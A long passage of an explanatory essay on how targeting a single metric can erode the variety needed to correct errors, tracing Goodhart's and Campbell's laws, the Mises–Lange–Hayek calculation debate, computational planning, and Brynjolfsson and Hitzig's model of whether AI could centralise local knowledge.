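# Optimising a society for one measure, and the variety it needs to correct its errors

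## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and public services often guide their decisions by numbers such as economic growth, examination results or hospital waiting times. They usually reward people for improving these numbers, and social scientists have argued for half a century about the side effects. Much of that argument is about the effects on the number itself. A further claim is that an organisation, or a whole society, that pushes hard on one measure may lose the differing practices and independent reports through which its members would have noticed and corrected their mistakes.

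The claim is a chain of four steps:

1. A metric becomes a target.
2. Effort and money move to whatever raises the target.
3. Other practices, and reports that do not depend on the target, disappear.
4. When something later goes wrong, nobody notices, or people notice and have no alternative left to switch to.

Each step can fail to happen even if the earlier ones did, so each needs its own evidence. If, to use invented numbers, each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, all four will happen only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Records of teachers drilling pupils for a test are evidence that effort moves towards the measure, but not that other ways of teaching died out, let alone that the school could not have gone back to them.

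### The terms, in one example

Suppose a city runs its clinics to cut waiting times. Its health office records each clinic's average number of days between a patient's call and the appointment. That average is a metric, a quantity that someone measures and uses to judge performance. It becomes a target when the office attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to it, for example by tying each clinic's budget to it. To "raise" such a target means to improve the score, in this case by shortening the wait. The average is also a proxy, a metric that stands in for something people value but find harder to measure, here timely and useful care. Proxies are normal in social statistics. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can stand in for things nobody can measure directly.

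Many metrics never become targets. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always determined who got jobs, money and power, while the census had been used for so little that for decades officials neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts by it.

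Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system selects or rewards people for doing better on the target measure. Reporting clinics' waiting times in an annual report exerts very little pressure, while closing the slowest clinic every year exerts a great deal. The closures work partly by selection. Even if no manager changes anything, the clinics still open after ten years will be the ones that had short waits to begin with.

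Variety is the number and spread of different practices, beliefs or responses in a system at one time. Ten clinics that each book patients in a different way have more variety than ten that all book them the same way, though not much more if the ways differ only in the layout of a form. Feedback is information about results that returns to people who can change what they do. A nurse's knowledge that diabetic patients leave with half their questions unanswered becomes feedback when it reaches somebody who can lengthen the appointments.

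### Errors of execution, of method and of goal

"Mistakes" covers several kinds of error, and a loss of variety makes some harder to correct than others. Suppose the city decides to cut waits by sending every booking through one central telephone line. If the operators forget to refill cancelled appointments, the city has made an error of execution, because it is carrying out its chosen method badly. If the operators do everything right but evening opening would have cut waits further, the city has made an error of method, because the one it chose is not the best way to reach its goal. If waits fall because doctors now give each patient six minutes, and people with complicated illnesses go home untreated, the city has made an error of goal, because its target differs from what it values or should value.

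The health office can find unfilled appointments in its own figures, because empty slots lengthen the wait. Uniformity helps with this, since a clinic that departs from the common procedure is easy to spot. But to discover that evening opening works better, the office needs at least one clinic that has tried it, so that it can compare results. No number of experiments with booking systems will reveal the untreated patients as long as the office judges every experiment by the wait. To learn about them, it needs reports on something other than the wait from a nurse, a patients' group, or the emergency ward where the untreated people eventually turn up. So the city could be very good at correcting its methods, and improve every year, yet have no way to find out that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

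An error of goal is harder to correct when the city's values are themselves mistaken. The nurse's report works because the city already cares about people with complicated illnesses. In a city that didn't, everyone might see a truthful report as irrelevant. Correcting the error would then seem to require people who value different things, not just people who see different facts.

Campbell also observed that meters in physics laboratories often malfunction, and that people usually detect the fault by drawing on unquantified knowledge and assumptions about what the meter should show. He wanted evaluators of social programmes to collect the judgements of staff, clients, clients' families and people in the neighbourhood. Where these judgements contradicted the numbers, he would treat the numbers as suspect until someone understood why. He thought neither source infallible, and regretted that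 American evaluators were not yet combining the two. His argument is the clearest early statement of why independent reports might matter, though it relies on an analogy with laboratory meters.

Campbell's grimmest example of a goal going wrong is the American body count in Vietnam. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and unbelievably large, so the military tried to measure them more honestly with a more conservative figure that counted only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge battalions by the count. In his account, having bodies to count became a military goal in its own right, alongside or in place of older goals such as gaining control of territory.

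### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two maxims come up often in this literature. Neither is the same as the four-step claim, so it helps to see how their authors stated them.

Charles Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when many countries were adopting targets for the quantity of money in the economy. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and the abstract of Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to Radix UK's *Big data*, an article that draws on an interview with him, Goodhart noticed that whichever measure of money a country targeted soon lost its relationship to national income. He stated the general point in Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's Law and Machine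 Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the wording, which is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about real relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. McIntyre (2000) quotes a popular encyclopaedia's explanation that if the money supply is controlled by restricting one kind of asset, banks can respond by inventing another. The old relationship between money and income was real, but it held when banks had no reason to do this. Kay (2012), in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, writes that a measure adopted as a target loses the information content that made it seem relevant, because people change their behaviour to meet it.

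The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities. Her wording is much broader than Goodhart's remark, which was about relationships between statistics. He seems never to have meant it to be taken so seriously, and told an interviewer that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

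Campbell reached his law separately. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and the text dates from December 1976, but people often cite the journal version, Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes ...". He called these "pessimistic laws" and said they held "at least" for the American scene. He took his evidence for them seriously but described it as predominantly anecdotal.

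Judging people by an indicator can corrupt both the indicator and the work it measures. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could corrupt this indicator by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, and outsiders could hardly check because no independent record of the complaints existed. In an employment office, the indicators corrupted the work. Rating staff by the number of cases they handled led to quick, ineffective interviews, and rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect those who most needed help.

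Goodhart's law is about a measure becoming unreliable. Campbell's law is about that and about the work getting worse too, so it covers the four-step chain as far as the movement of effort. Neither law mentions the loss of alternatives, and either problem can occur without the other. Police who merely leave complaints out of the register have ruined a statistic, but they may go on policing in as many different ways as before. Even if the city's waiting-time figures stay accurate and patients do want short waits, all the clinics might copy whichever one has the shortest wait until only one booking system remains. If new circumstances then arose that this system handled badly, the city would be in trouble even though Goodhart's law did not apply.

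Later writers have tried to make the law precise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which optimising a metric can stop helping or start to do harm, and other authors have built mathematical models of them. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician who knows what it costs people to manipulate their data can correct for the manipulation, so even the measure's decay is not inevitable.

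### Why anyone uses targets

Despite these two laws, there is a good case for targets. One reason is that numbers allow comparison. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, discussing Nguyen's ideas, contrasts a numeric grade with a deep analysis of a student's whole portfolio and work in class. Officials can use the grade in different contexts, add it to other grades, and base a decision on it. Numbers also allow accountability. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015) describes, critically, the hope of replacing judgement, which people regard as personal and self-interested, with information that looks hard and objective. This hope is reasonable. Campbell himself complained of administrators who thought it presumptuous to choose a programme's participants by lottery but were willing to use their "own incompetent and partisan judgement". Similarly, in a city without a waiting-time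 target, patients with well-connected relatives may wait least.

A shared target also helps with coordination. Thirty clinics with the same target can plan staff and budgets together without anyone at the centre telling each clinic how to run its day. This is an advantage if, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, the facts needed for such planning are too scattered for any centre to hold. Because the target sets the goal but not the method, it could even increase variety by giving clinics a reason to try things they otherwise wouldn't. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) assumes that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and treats the distortions they cause as a design problem.

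A subtler defence is that a programme needs committed backing to get a proper trial. Campbell wanted reformers to justify a programme by the seriousness of the problem rather than by certainty about one answer, so that they could try other solutions if the first one failed. Shaver and Staines replied in 1971 that this was a failure of leadership. On their view, institutions resist change, and a reformer who professes only tentative faith in a programme will get a half-hearted trial of it. Campbell reported the objection fairly and did not claim to have answered it. If Shaver and Staines are right, keeping alternatives open weakens the trial each one gets, and an organisation that goes too far in this may never learn whether any of its methods works.

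Campbell still supported measurement. He wanted to find arrangements that expose corruption and build them into institutions. In one American experiment that paid contractors according to their pupils' test gains, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers. In a later experiment, the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell also favoured using several imperfect indicators at once, though he noted that another researcher, Ridgway, doubted this would help. More indicators would give the city more chances to notice its untreated patients, but would not by themselves preserve a second way of running a clinic.

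### What different kinds of evidence can show

The easiest part of the chain to test is whether effort follows a target. Field studies in schools, hospitals and public offices can compare places that had a target with places that did not, and can sometimes detect people gaming the figures. But a study of a few years cannot show whether a practice that died out would have been needed twenty years later. Historical cases can cover that long a period, and some may show all four steps in order. However, historians tend to write about disasters, in which many things go wrong at once. A government that set output targets may also have jailed the people who reported bad news, which makes it hard to say how much of the damage the targets did.

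Economic and formal theory can show that one step follows from another under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In experiments on groups, unlike in history or theory, a researcher can change how much people know of one another's answers and keep everything else the same. These experiments usually involve a small group working for a short time on a problem with a known solution, so they bear mainly on errors of method. Simulations of learning systems, meaning software that changes its behaviour in response to measured results, allow far longer runs and exact control of optimisation pressure. However, the designer writes the goal into the program, so an error of goal can appear only if the designer also supplies a separate standard of what is worth having.

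By studying how people use AI, researchers can learn whether many people who consult the same few systems come to write, choose or think more alike. This is evidence about variety, and only indirectly about mistakes. When the error is in a society's values and the consequences would unfold over centuries, researchers have to rely mostly on philosophical argument. It can clarify what a society would lose by settling on the wrong measure of value, but not how likely any society is to do so.

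## The knowledge problem: why a planner lacks the facts it would need

A centrally planned economy is the extreme case of a society run by targets, because one authority sets the goals and, in the strictest versions, also chooses the methods. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether any authority could know enough to do this. Both sides mostly assumed the goal was to give people more of what they wanted from the same resources. They disagreed about whether a planner could find a good method of reaching that goal, or notice when a method was bad.

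### Mises: machines without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which described a state that owned every mine, factory and machine. Its citizens could still trade the goods they received for their own use, and could use money to do it. A drinker, for example, could swap his soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer. If one cigar regularly exchanged for five cigarettes, officials would learn something about what people wanted. But because the state would own all the blast furnaces, nobody could buy or sell one, and they would have no price.

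Mises gave the example of a proposed railway, which would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery but reduce the labour and materials needed to transport some goods. With prices, an official can add up the costs and compare them with the savings. Without prices, he has only quantities, such as tonnes of coal and hours of labour, and no common unit for working out whether the savings exceed the costs. Mises granted that the authorities might know exactly which goods people needed most, but argued that they would still not know the most economical way to produce them.

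He argued that counting everything in hours of labour would not help. Suppose two products each take ten hours in all, including the time spent extracting materials, but the first uses two units of a scarce ore and the second uses one. Measured in hours, the two products are equal, although the first uses twice as much ore.

Mises concluded that in such an economy nobody could judge beforehand whether a change would succeed, or determine afterwards whether it had. Even a society that agreed completely about its goal would therefore lack the feedback it needed to tell good methods from bad ones. He made an exception for a static economy, in which the same events recur for ever and officials can go on doing what worked before.

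Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, defend socialist planning and complain that Mises judged capitalism and socialism by different standards. He accepted money as a good enough unit of calculation while admitting it has serious defects, but dismissed labour time altogether because he found two defects in it. They have a point. His argument makes it plausible that planning without prices would be clumsy and wasteful, which is a weaker conclusion than his claim that it was impossible.

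### Lange: prices without a market

In 1936 and 1937 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planner could have prices for machines without a market for them. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already written the conditions for a balanced socialist economy as a set of simultaneous equations, whose solution would include the prices. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once, and Lange answered that nobody would need to.

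In his scheme, a planning board posts a price for steel, say 100. Each plant manager treats that price as fixed, picks the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost, and expands output until one more unit costs as much to make as it will sell for. If the managers then order 1,200 tonnes of steel and the supply is 1,000, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers the price. By repeating this for every input, the board should approach the prices that solve the equations, though its members know nothing about making steel.

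In his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Jacek Kochanowicz summarises the objections to central planning that Hayek published in 1940. Hayek argued that checking whether each manager had chosen the cheapest method would take a great many controllers, because they would have to compare its cost with the costs of methods the manager had not used. He also doubted that a planning board could change its prices as fast as circumstances changed.

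Shortages can also spread before the board has found the right price. In a market, a scarce delivery of steel goes to whoever pays most. As Cottrell and Cockshott point out, Lange's managers only submit requests, and if the requests exceed the supply, a plant that doesn't get its steel may be unable to supply machine parts to the next. Lange's own views on whether socialism was feasible changed back and forth throughout his life, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*.

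### Hayek: facts that do not fit into a report

The equations start from data about what people want and what the available resources can do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody ever has these data in one place, so even a perfect method of solving the equations would leave the main difficulty unsolved.

Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge of general rules from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a machine stands idle on Thursdays or that a worker has a skill his employer isn't using. He conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best of the first kind. His examples of the second include the shipper who earns his living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. He thought such knowledge was as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique. It also goes out of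 date quickly. In his account, goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

This led him to a remark about statistics that applies to metrics in general. Compiling figures for a central authority means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may be exactly what matters for a decision. Suppose nine patients at a clinic wait one day each and the tenth waits 91 days. Their average wait is ten days, the same as at a clinic where everybody waits ten. A health office that receives only the averages can't tell the two clinics apart, but a nurse at the first may know what went wrong in the tenth patient's case and be able to put it right.

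A price is also a single number that leaves almost everything out, but people can respond to it sensibly without knowing why it changed, and most never find out. Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a mine floods, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery whose manager knows that glass jars would cost only slightly more switches some of its output to jars. A solder maker with no good substitute keeps buying tin at the higher price. The cannery's orders push up the price of jars, so a jam company that has never bought tin switches to waxed cartons.

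Each buyer in the example combined the price with facts that only he knew, such as the cost of changing his own production line. A statistic, by contrast, usually goes from people who know the local facts to an office that has to decide without knowing them.

Angry Bear's *Hayek on The Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) points out that Hayek's tin example shows people adjusting in the right direction, but not that the outcome is efficient or even close to it. Hayek admitted that the adjustments were probably never perfect. His claim that users of tin need not know why it had become scarce is weaker. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, reply that a sensible manager would want to know whether the miners were on strike or the world's tin was running out, because a manager would wait out a strike and rebuild the factory only if the shortage was going to last. That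 seems right, though the price still spares people a great deal of investigation.

### Facts that nobody has yet

So far the planner's difficulty has been collecting facts that already exist, scattered among millions of people. Hayek went further in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), arguing that people compete to find out things that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. It would be absurd to hold a race if everybody knew who would win. In the same way, nobody knows which goods are worth making, or who can make them most cheaply, until rivals have tried, so a planner could not collect these facts even with better questionnaires.

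Some knowledge also exists only as skill. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that we can know more than we can tell. Hayek, who cited Polanyi's work on scientific research, wrote that much of what people bring to a market is an ability to spot certain conditions. They cannot describe this ability in detail or report it to a government agency, and they can use it effectively only when they learn from prices what others want.

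The economist Israel Kirzner later made this ability to notice things, which he called alertness, central to his theory. A trader who searches for the lowest price of copper knows what she is looking for and can decide how long to look. An alert trader notices something nobody had thought to look into, such as that people in one town are throwing away what people in the next town pay for. A planning office can order a search, but it is harder to see how it could order people to notice what no one yet suspects.

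The most important part of the argument for the question of variety is that some knowledge may come into existence only when people try different things. If so, a society that stops doing this stops producing that knowledge, however good its records are, whereas one very well-informed office could in principle replace all the separate decision-makers if knowledge were merely scattered among them. Hayek added that a few people must be free to experiment even when the majority would rather they did not.

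But the same process also reduces variety because, as Hayek says, competition forces everyone who depends on the market to imitate successful improvements. In a hypothetical example, ten bakers each try a different new method, and each method has a one-in-ten chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 65%, compared with 10% if all ten try the same method. The average number of successful bakers is one in both cases, so variety helps only if the unsuccessful bakers can copy a successful one. Once they have, all ten use the same method, and the next improvement has to come from someone who departs from it.

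Hayek acknowledged that nobody can measure how much competition discovers in the cases that matter, because an observer could identify what a market had failed to find only by already knowing it. He thought the history of civilisation showed that societies with competition discover more than others do, which is a reasonable reading, but those societies also differed in many other ways. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013), a critical reappraisal, separates Hayek's claim that competition uses dispersed knowledge from his claim that it creates new knowledge, and the tin example supports only the first.

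### What computers change

Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in the late 1930s, showed that a planner can calculate prices without any buying or selling. Suppose a workshop has 100 kilograms of tin and 80 hours of labour. A lamp takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour, and the plan values it at 5 points. A kettle takes 1 kilogram and 2 hours, and the plan values it at 4 points. The best plan is to make 40 lamps and 20 kettles, which uses all the tin and labour and scores 280 points. With one more kilogram of tin the workshop could score 282, and with one more hour of labour it could score 281. So the "shadow price" of tin is 2 points per kilogram, and that of labour is 1 point per hour. A manager can use these prices much as he would use market prices. If a new method saves a kilogram of tin but takes an extra hour of labour, he should adopt it.

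This answers much of Mises's original challenge, because it supplies a common unit for tin and labour. But the shadow prices depend on the points. If people actually value a kettle at 7, tin is worth 1 point and labour 3, and the new method is a mistake that the planner could not detect from the calculation. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a planning algorithm that adopts Kantorovich's assumptions, and expressly leaves aside how the planners arrive at their requirements.

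By 1967 Lange thought computers had settled his old dispute with Hayek and Robbins. He argued that a machine could solve the equations in less than a second and asked, "so what's the trouble?" He called the market an old-fashioned computing device, slow and prone to cycles. But he conceded that some economic problems were too complex for any computer and that the market might have to handle those.

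Cottrell and Cockshott worked out the computing time in detail. They wanted the total labour that goes into each product, directly and through its inputs. For product *i* this is

vᵢ = λᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

where λᵢ is the direct labour in one unit of the product, aᵢⱼ is the amount of product *j* it uses up, and vⱼ is the total labour in a unit of *j*. They took the Soviet economy's estimated 10 million products and a supercomputer of the mid-1980s. The standard method of solving the equations exactly would take about 1.5 million years. A method of successive approximation would take about three years. But most products use perhaps a hundred direct inputs, not 10 million, and a program that skips all the zeros would finish in about 17 minutes. (The first Soviet model of this kind, in 1960, distinguished only 157 products.)

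So the objection that nobody could do the sums has lost most of its force. Ova (2026) takes the other side of the debate in *Crisis without Collapse* but concedes this point, estimating that a much larger problem, with 10 billion variables, would take about six days to solve. Fixed costs and indivisible units such as whole factories make the problem far harder, and so does planning for many possible futures. But as Ova says, markets do not find the exact optimum either.

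Planners still need accurate numbers from the managers who report to them. Ova argues that if a manager can get more steel by exaggerating his needs, and faces no penalty for it, he will exaggerate and the planners will learn nothing from his reports. They could charge him for the steel, but that would bring back something like a price. Ova supports this with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that no arrangement between a single buyer and a single seller can guarantee honest reports, voluntary participation, a balanced budget and full efficiency all at once. The theorem applies to markets as much as to planners, so it cannot by itself show that markets do better.

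Defenders of planning have a partial answer to how a planner would learn what consumers want. In Cottrell and Cockshott's system, people still show this by choosing what to buy out of a limited income. Cockshott and Cottrell admit that information about production is harder to gather, but they think Hayek exaggerated the difficulty. Firms already record their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which a planner could collect. American Airlines' computerised booking system gave any travel agent the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought only a shipper on the spot could have. Some knowledge is too local to send anywhere, such as which worker is fastest at which task, but a factory can use it to fulfil its part of a central plan.

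The airline example shows that the boundary between local and central knowledge moves with technology, which Hayek did not allow for. But the booking system works because somebody has already decided which facts matter (the route, the date, the number of empty seats) and made a field for each. It is less useful for facts that nobody has thought to record. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have suggested that machine learning can pick up such facts, but whether it can is a separate question from whether a computer can solve the equations.

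A table of inputs and outputs also leaves out products that do not exist yet. Samothrakis (2024), who is sympathetic to planning, observes in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* that planners who started from the quantities of 2023 could, after much effort, arrive in 2030 at "a perfect 2023 economy". Cottrell and Cockshott had anticipated something like this, and proposed setting aside a share of society's labour for experiments and dividing it between two or more parallel agencies, so that an inventor rejected by one could apply to another. Their proposal is sensible, and in making it they accept that planners, too, need more than one judge of what is worth trying.

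Samothrakis notes that conglomerates source and sell billions of different products, and that their managers do much of this by internal planning. This is strong evidence against any claim that planning fails beyond a certain size. It does not refute Hayek, however, because these companies still rely on market prices. Mises had already observed that a company's branches can calculate their success only because outside markets supply the prices of the things they use. Ova describes the retailer Walmart as a plan on the inside, disciplined by prices outside. If Walmart's managers plan badly, shoppers can go elsewhere and other retailers can study the mistake. Under a single planner for the whole economy, there would be no other retailers to serve those shoppers or learn from the mistake.

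### Profit is a single metric too

One could object that the market economy seems to be the leading example of the danger of running a society for one measure, since every firm in it needs profit to survive. Cottrell and Cockshott call profit the standard case of a single quantity that people maximise, and deny that it measures how well needs are met. Luxury cars may earn more than simple housing because rich people have more to spend, and a firm can cut its costs by using up a cheap natural resource.

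Businesses can all measure themselves by profit and still differ, partly because profit doesn't give them all the same target. Hayek argued that a market serves the different ends of everyone who takes part, rather than a single ranking of ends. A baker and a piano tuner both want a profit, but they earn it by doing different things for different people. Clinics that all compete to shorten the same wait have much less reason to differ.

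The other part is that people who disagree about how to make a profit can test their ideas. An entrepreneur who thinks the established bakers are wrong doesn't have to persuade them or a planning board. She needs only enough customers and either her own savings or one willing lender. If she is wrong, she and her lender lose their money and the other bakeries carry on, but if she is right, the others can copy her. Freedom to enter the market matters most here because it restores the variety that imitation removes. Private ownership doesn't guarantee any of this, since established firms can keep newcomers out, and owners who expect a government rescue do not bear their own losses.

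Even a market with easy entry, though, selects for profit. Mises gave the example of a man planning a waterworks that would spoil a beautiful waterfall. The beauty has no price, so the man cannot put it into his accounts, but Mises saw no difficulty in this because the man could give the waterfall whatever weight he thought it deserved. A monopolist or a government could do so, but a firm with competitors may lose business to a rival that cares less about waterfalls, and after some years the surviving firms will be those that built the cheaper waterworks. So competition can preserve many ways of making a profit while removing the people who would have sacrificed profit for something else, unless laws, charities or public bodies protect what those people valued.

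Markets can also fail at processing information. When a factory's smoke harms people who have no claim against it, the price of its products is too low, and buyers who respond sensibly to that price add to the damage. The formal results showing that prices convey information efficiently assume, as Ova acknowledges, that there are no such unpriced harms. Lange thought a planning board could take account of these harms, and it could. A tax on smoke would also do so, and would let each factory find its own way of cutting its smoke.

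Herding is a different failure, and a more surprising one in a system that relies on independent judgement. Thousands of farmers may all see a high price for pork, raise more pigs, and bring them to market in the same month, which makes the price collapse. Lange cited such cycles as a defect of markets. Cockshott and Cottrell give the example of firms rushing to invest because tin or memory chips are fetching prices that cannot last. Having many separate decision-makers, each risking their own money, is not much protection when they all have the same information and interpret it in the same way.

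### Targets that leave the method open

Most targets dictate far less than a central plan does. Hayek's argument gives little reason to object to a waiting-time target if each clinic can choose how to meet it. It gives more reason if the health office also prescribes the booking system, or defines the target so narrowly that only one system can meet it.

It also matters how many institutions share the target. Mises noticed that the state and municipal enterprises of his day adopted technical improvements, and he attributed this to the private firms around them, because managers could see those firms' results and use their prices. Similarly, a school that works to a test target can learn from schools that do not. If every school in the country works to the same target, teachers and officials lose that comparison, even though the pressure on each school is no greater than before.

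How much a planner needs local knowledge also depends on the task. Both Mises and Hayek thought planning would be much easier in a world without change. Vaccinating children against measles is nearly the same job in every town and from one year to the next, so a national target loses little local knowledge. Caring for people with several chronic illnesses differs from patient to patient, and the person who knows what has changed since last month is usually not in the health office.

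All of this concerns errors of method. On errors of goal, Hayek mainly argues that people with different aims should be able to pursue them separately, which at least preserves a variety of aims. But prices reflect what people already want and can pay for. If most people want the wrong things, markets will supply those things efficiently, and anyone who hopes to change their minds will have to rely on the kind of open criticism that John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper defended.

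## Whether learning systems can gather that knowledge

*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) recounts that opponents of central planning had largely won the argument by the turn of the century, but the rise of AI has reopened it. The argument could reopen partly because neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively proved that planning is impossible in principle, according to Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024). Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people, though he stressed his uncertainty.

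Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most developed case that a learning system could overcome Hayek's problem, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They suppose that AI will be able to do all the cognitive work people do, and ask who should then own and control a business's assets. Their model is about firms, but they draw conclusions from it about whole economies.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

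In one example, two managers each run a café in a chain, and a headquarters deals with both. A manager can make her café more valuable by learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can foresee everything it will involve. So how hard she tries depends on what she expects to get when the three parties divide the proceeds, and that depends on who owns the cafés.

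Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the two managers and headquarters divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Under this rule, each receives what they would add to the earnings of those already present if the three entered a room one at a time, averaged over all six possible orders. In three of the orders, a given manager enters before headquarters and adds only what she could earn without it, because the managers cannot do business with each other unless headquarters is present. In one order she finds only headquarters there, and in two she arrives last.

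Suppose that a little extra effort from her would add £60 to what she and headquarters could earn with her café. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of that £60 she could earn without headquarters. If α is 0.2, she could earn £12 without them. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, for instance by combining their deliveries.

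If she owns her café, her effort adds £60 in one order out of six and £12 in three out of six, which averages £16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets nothing in the three orders where she enters before it. But in the order where she finds headquarters alone, it brings both cafés, and her effort adds £60 × λ, which averages £10 × λ. Her share from the orders in which she arrives last is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to try if λ is above 1.6. The general condition is

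λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could do nothing without headquarters (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.5, λ has to exceed 2.5. Headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be better even below the threshold.

To add local knowledge to the model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is worthless without its own manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. Owning the second café then gains headquarters nothing while it deals only with the first manager, because neither headquarters nor the first manager knows how to run it. The multiplier drops out of the calculation, and the first manager's effort earns her £10 under central ownership and £16 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentives in both cases, so local ownership is better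 however large λ is.

They present this result as a formal version of Hayek's argument, but it captures only part of that argument. Hayek thought the person on the spot should decide because she would decide better. In the model, the manager contributes her knowledge whoever owns the café, and local ownership works better because it gives her more reason to acquire that knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter in the same volume, the economist Avi Goldfarb rightly admits to "quibbles" with the leap from this model to sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

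### What AI changes in the model

AI changes two things. First, it makes more knowledge codifiable, meaning that people can record it and pass it on. Software can digitise old records, learn skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Only a shopkeeper might once have known that a customer kept buying peppermint ice cream, but analysts at Walmart's headquarters can now find this in the till data. Once headquarters can own a manager's knowledge as well as her ovens, the first condition applies again, and central ownership does better if λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

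Second, the centre can process more of what it receives. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can handle the information from only K of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership yields more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the bracket comes to about 1.20. λ then has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can process ten cafés, about 2.41 if it can process 50, and about 1.20 if it can process all 100. So better software could make central control a good idea for a chain where it had been a bad one, even if the cafés themselves didn't change.

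Some of that drop comes from the strong assumption that when headquarters owns a café it cannot process, the manager's effort there adds nothing until the whole group has assembled. If such a café lost only the benefit of coordination, the threshold at K = 50 would be about 1.41, and processing power would matter much less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't estimate λ or α for any actual business, so their conditions give the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

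### Evidence from shops and from a simulation

Their earliest case is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s ran its shops through a computer system at headquarters. The system used live forecasts of customer traffic to generate instructions for each shop on when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and by 1991 it had software that generated each store's orders. Managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock.

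They also report that large retailers have taken business from small ones. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. The share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Earlier studies by Brynjolfsson and other colleagues found that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

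Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. Market share is also an indirect measure of who decides, since a chain could grow while giving its managers more freedom. The Mrs. Fields case is better evidence because decisions visibly moved from the shops to headquarters. But a cookie shop sells a few products and faces much the same decisions every day, so it is one of the easier businesses to run from a distance. In their one example of an AI in full charge, Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small online shop. The shop failed to make a profit, although that was in 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

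*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. It scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality and corruption. The planner's mean loss was about 0.10, against about 0.27 for the better of two simulated markets, and the planner won in all fifteen main test economies.

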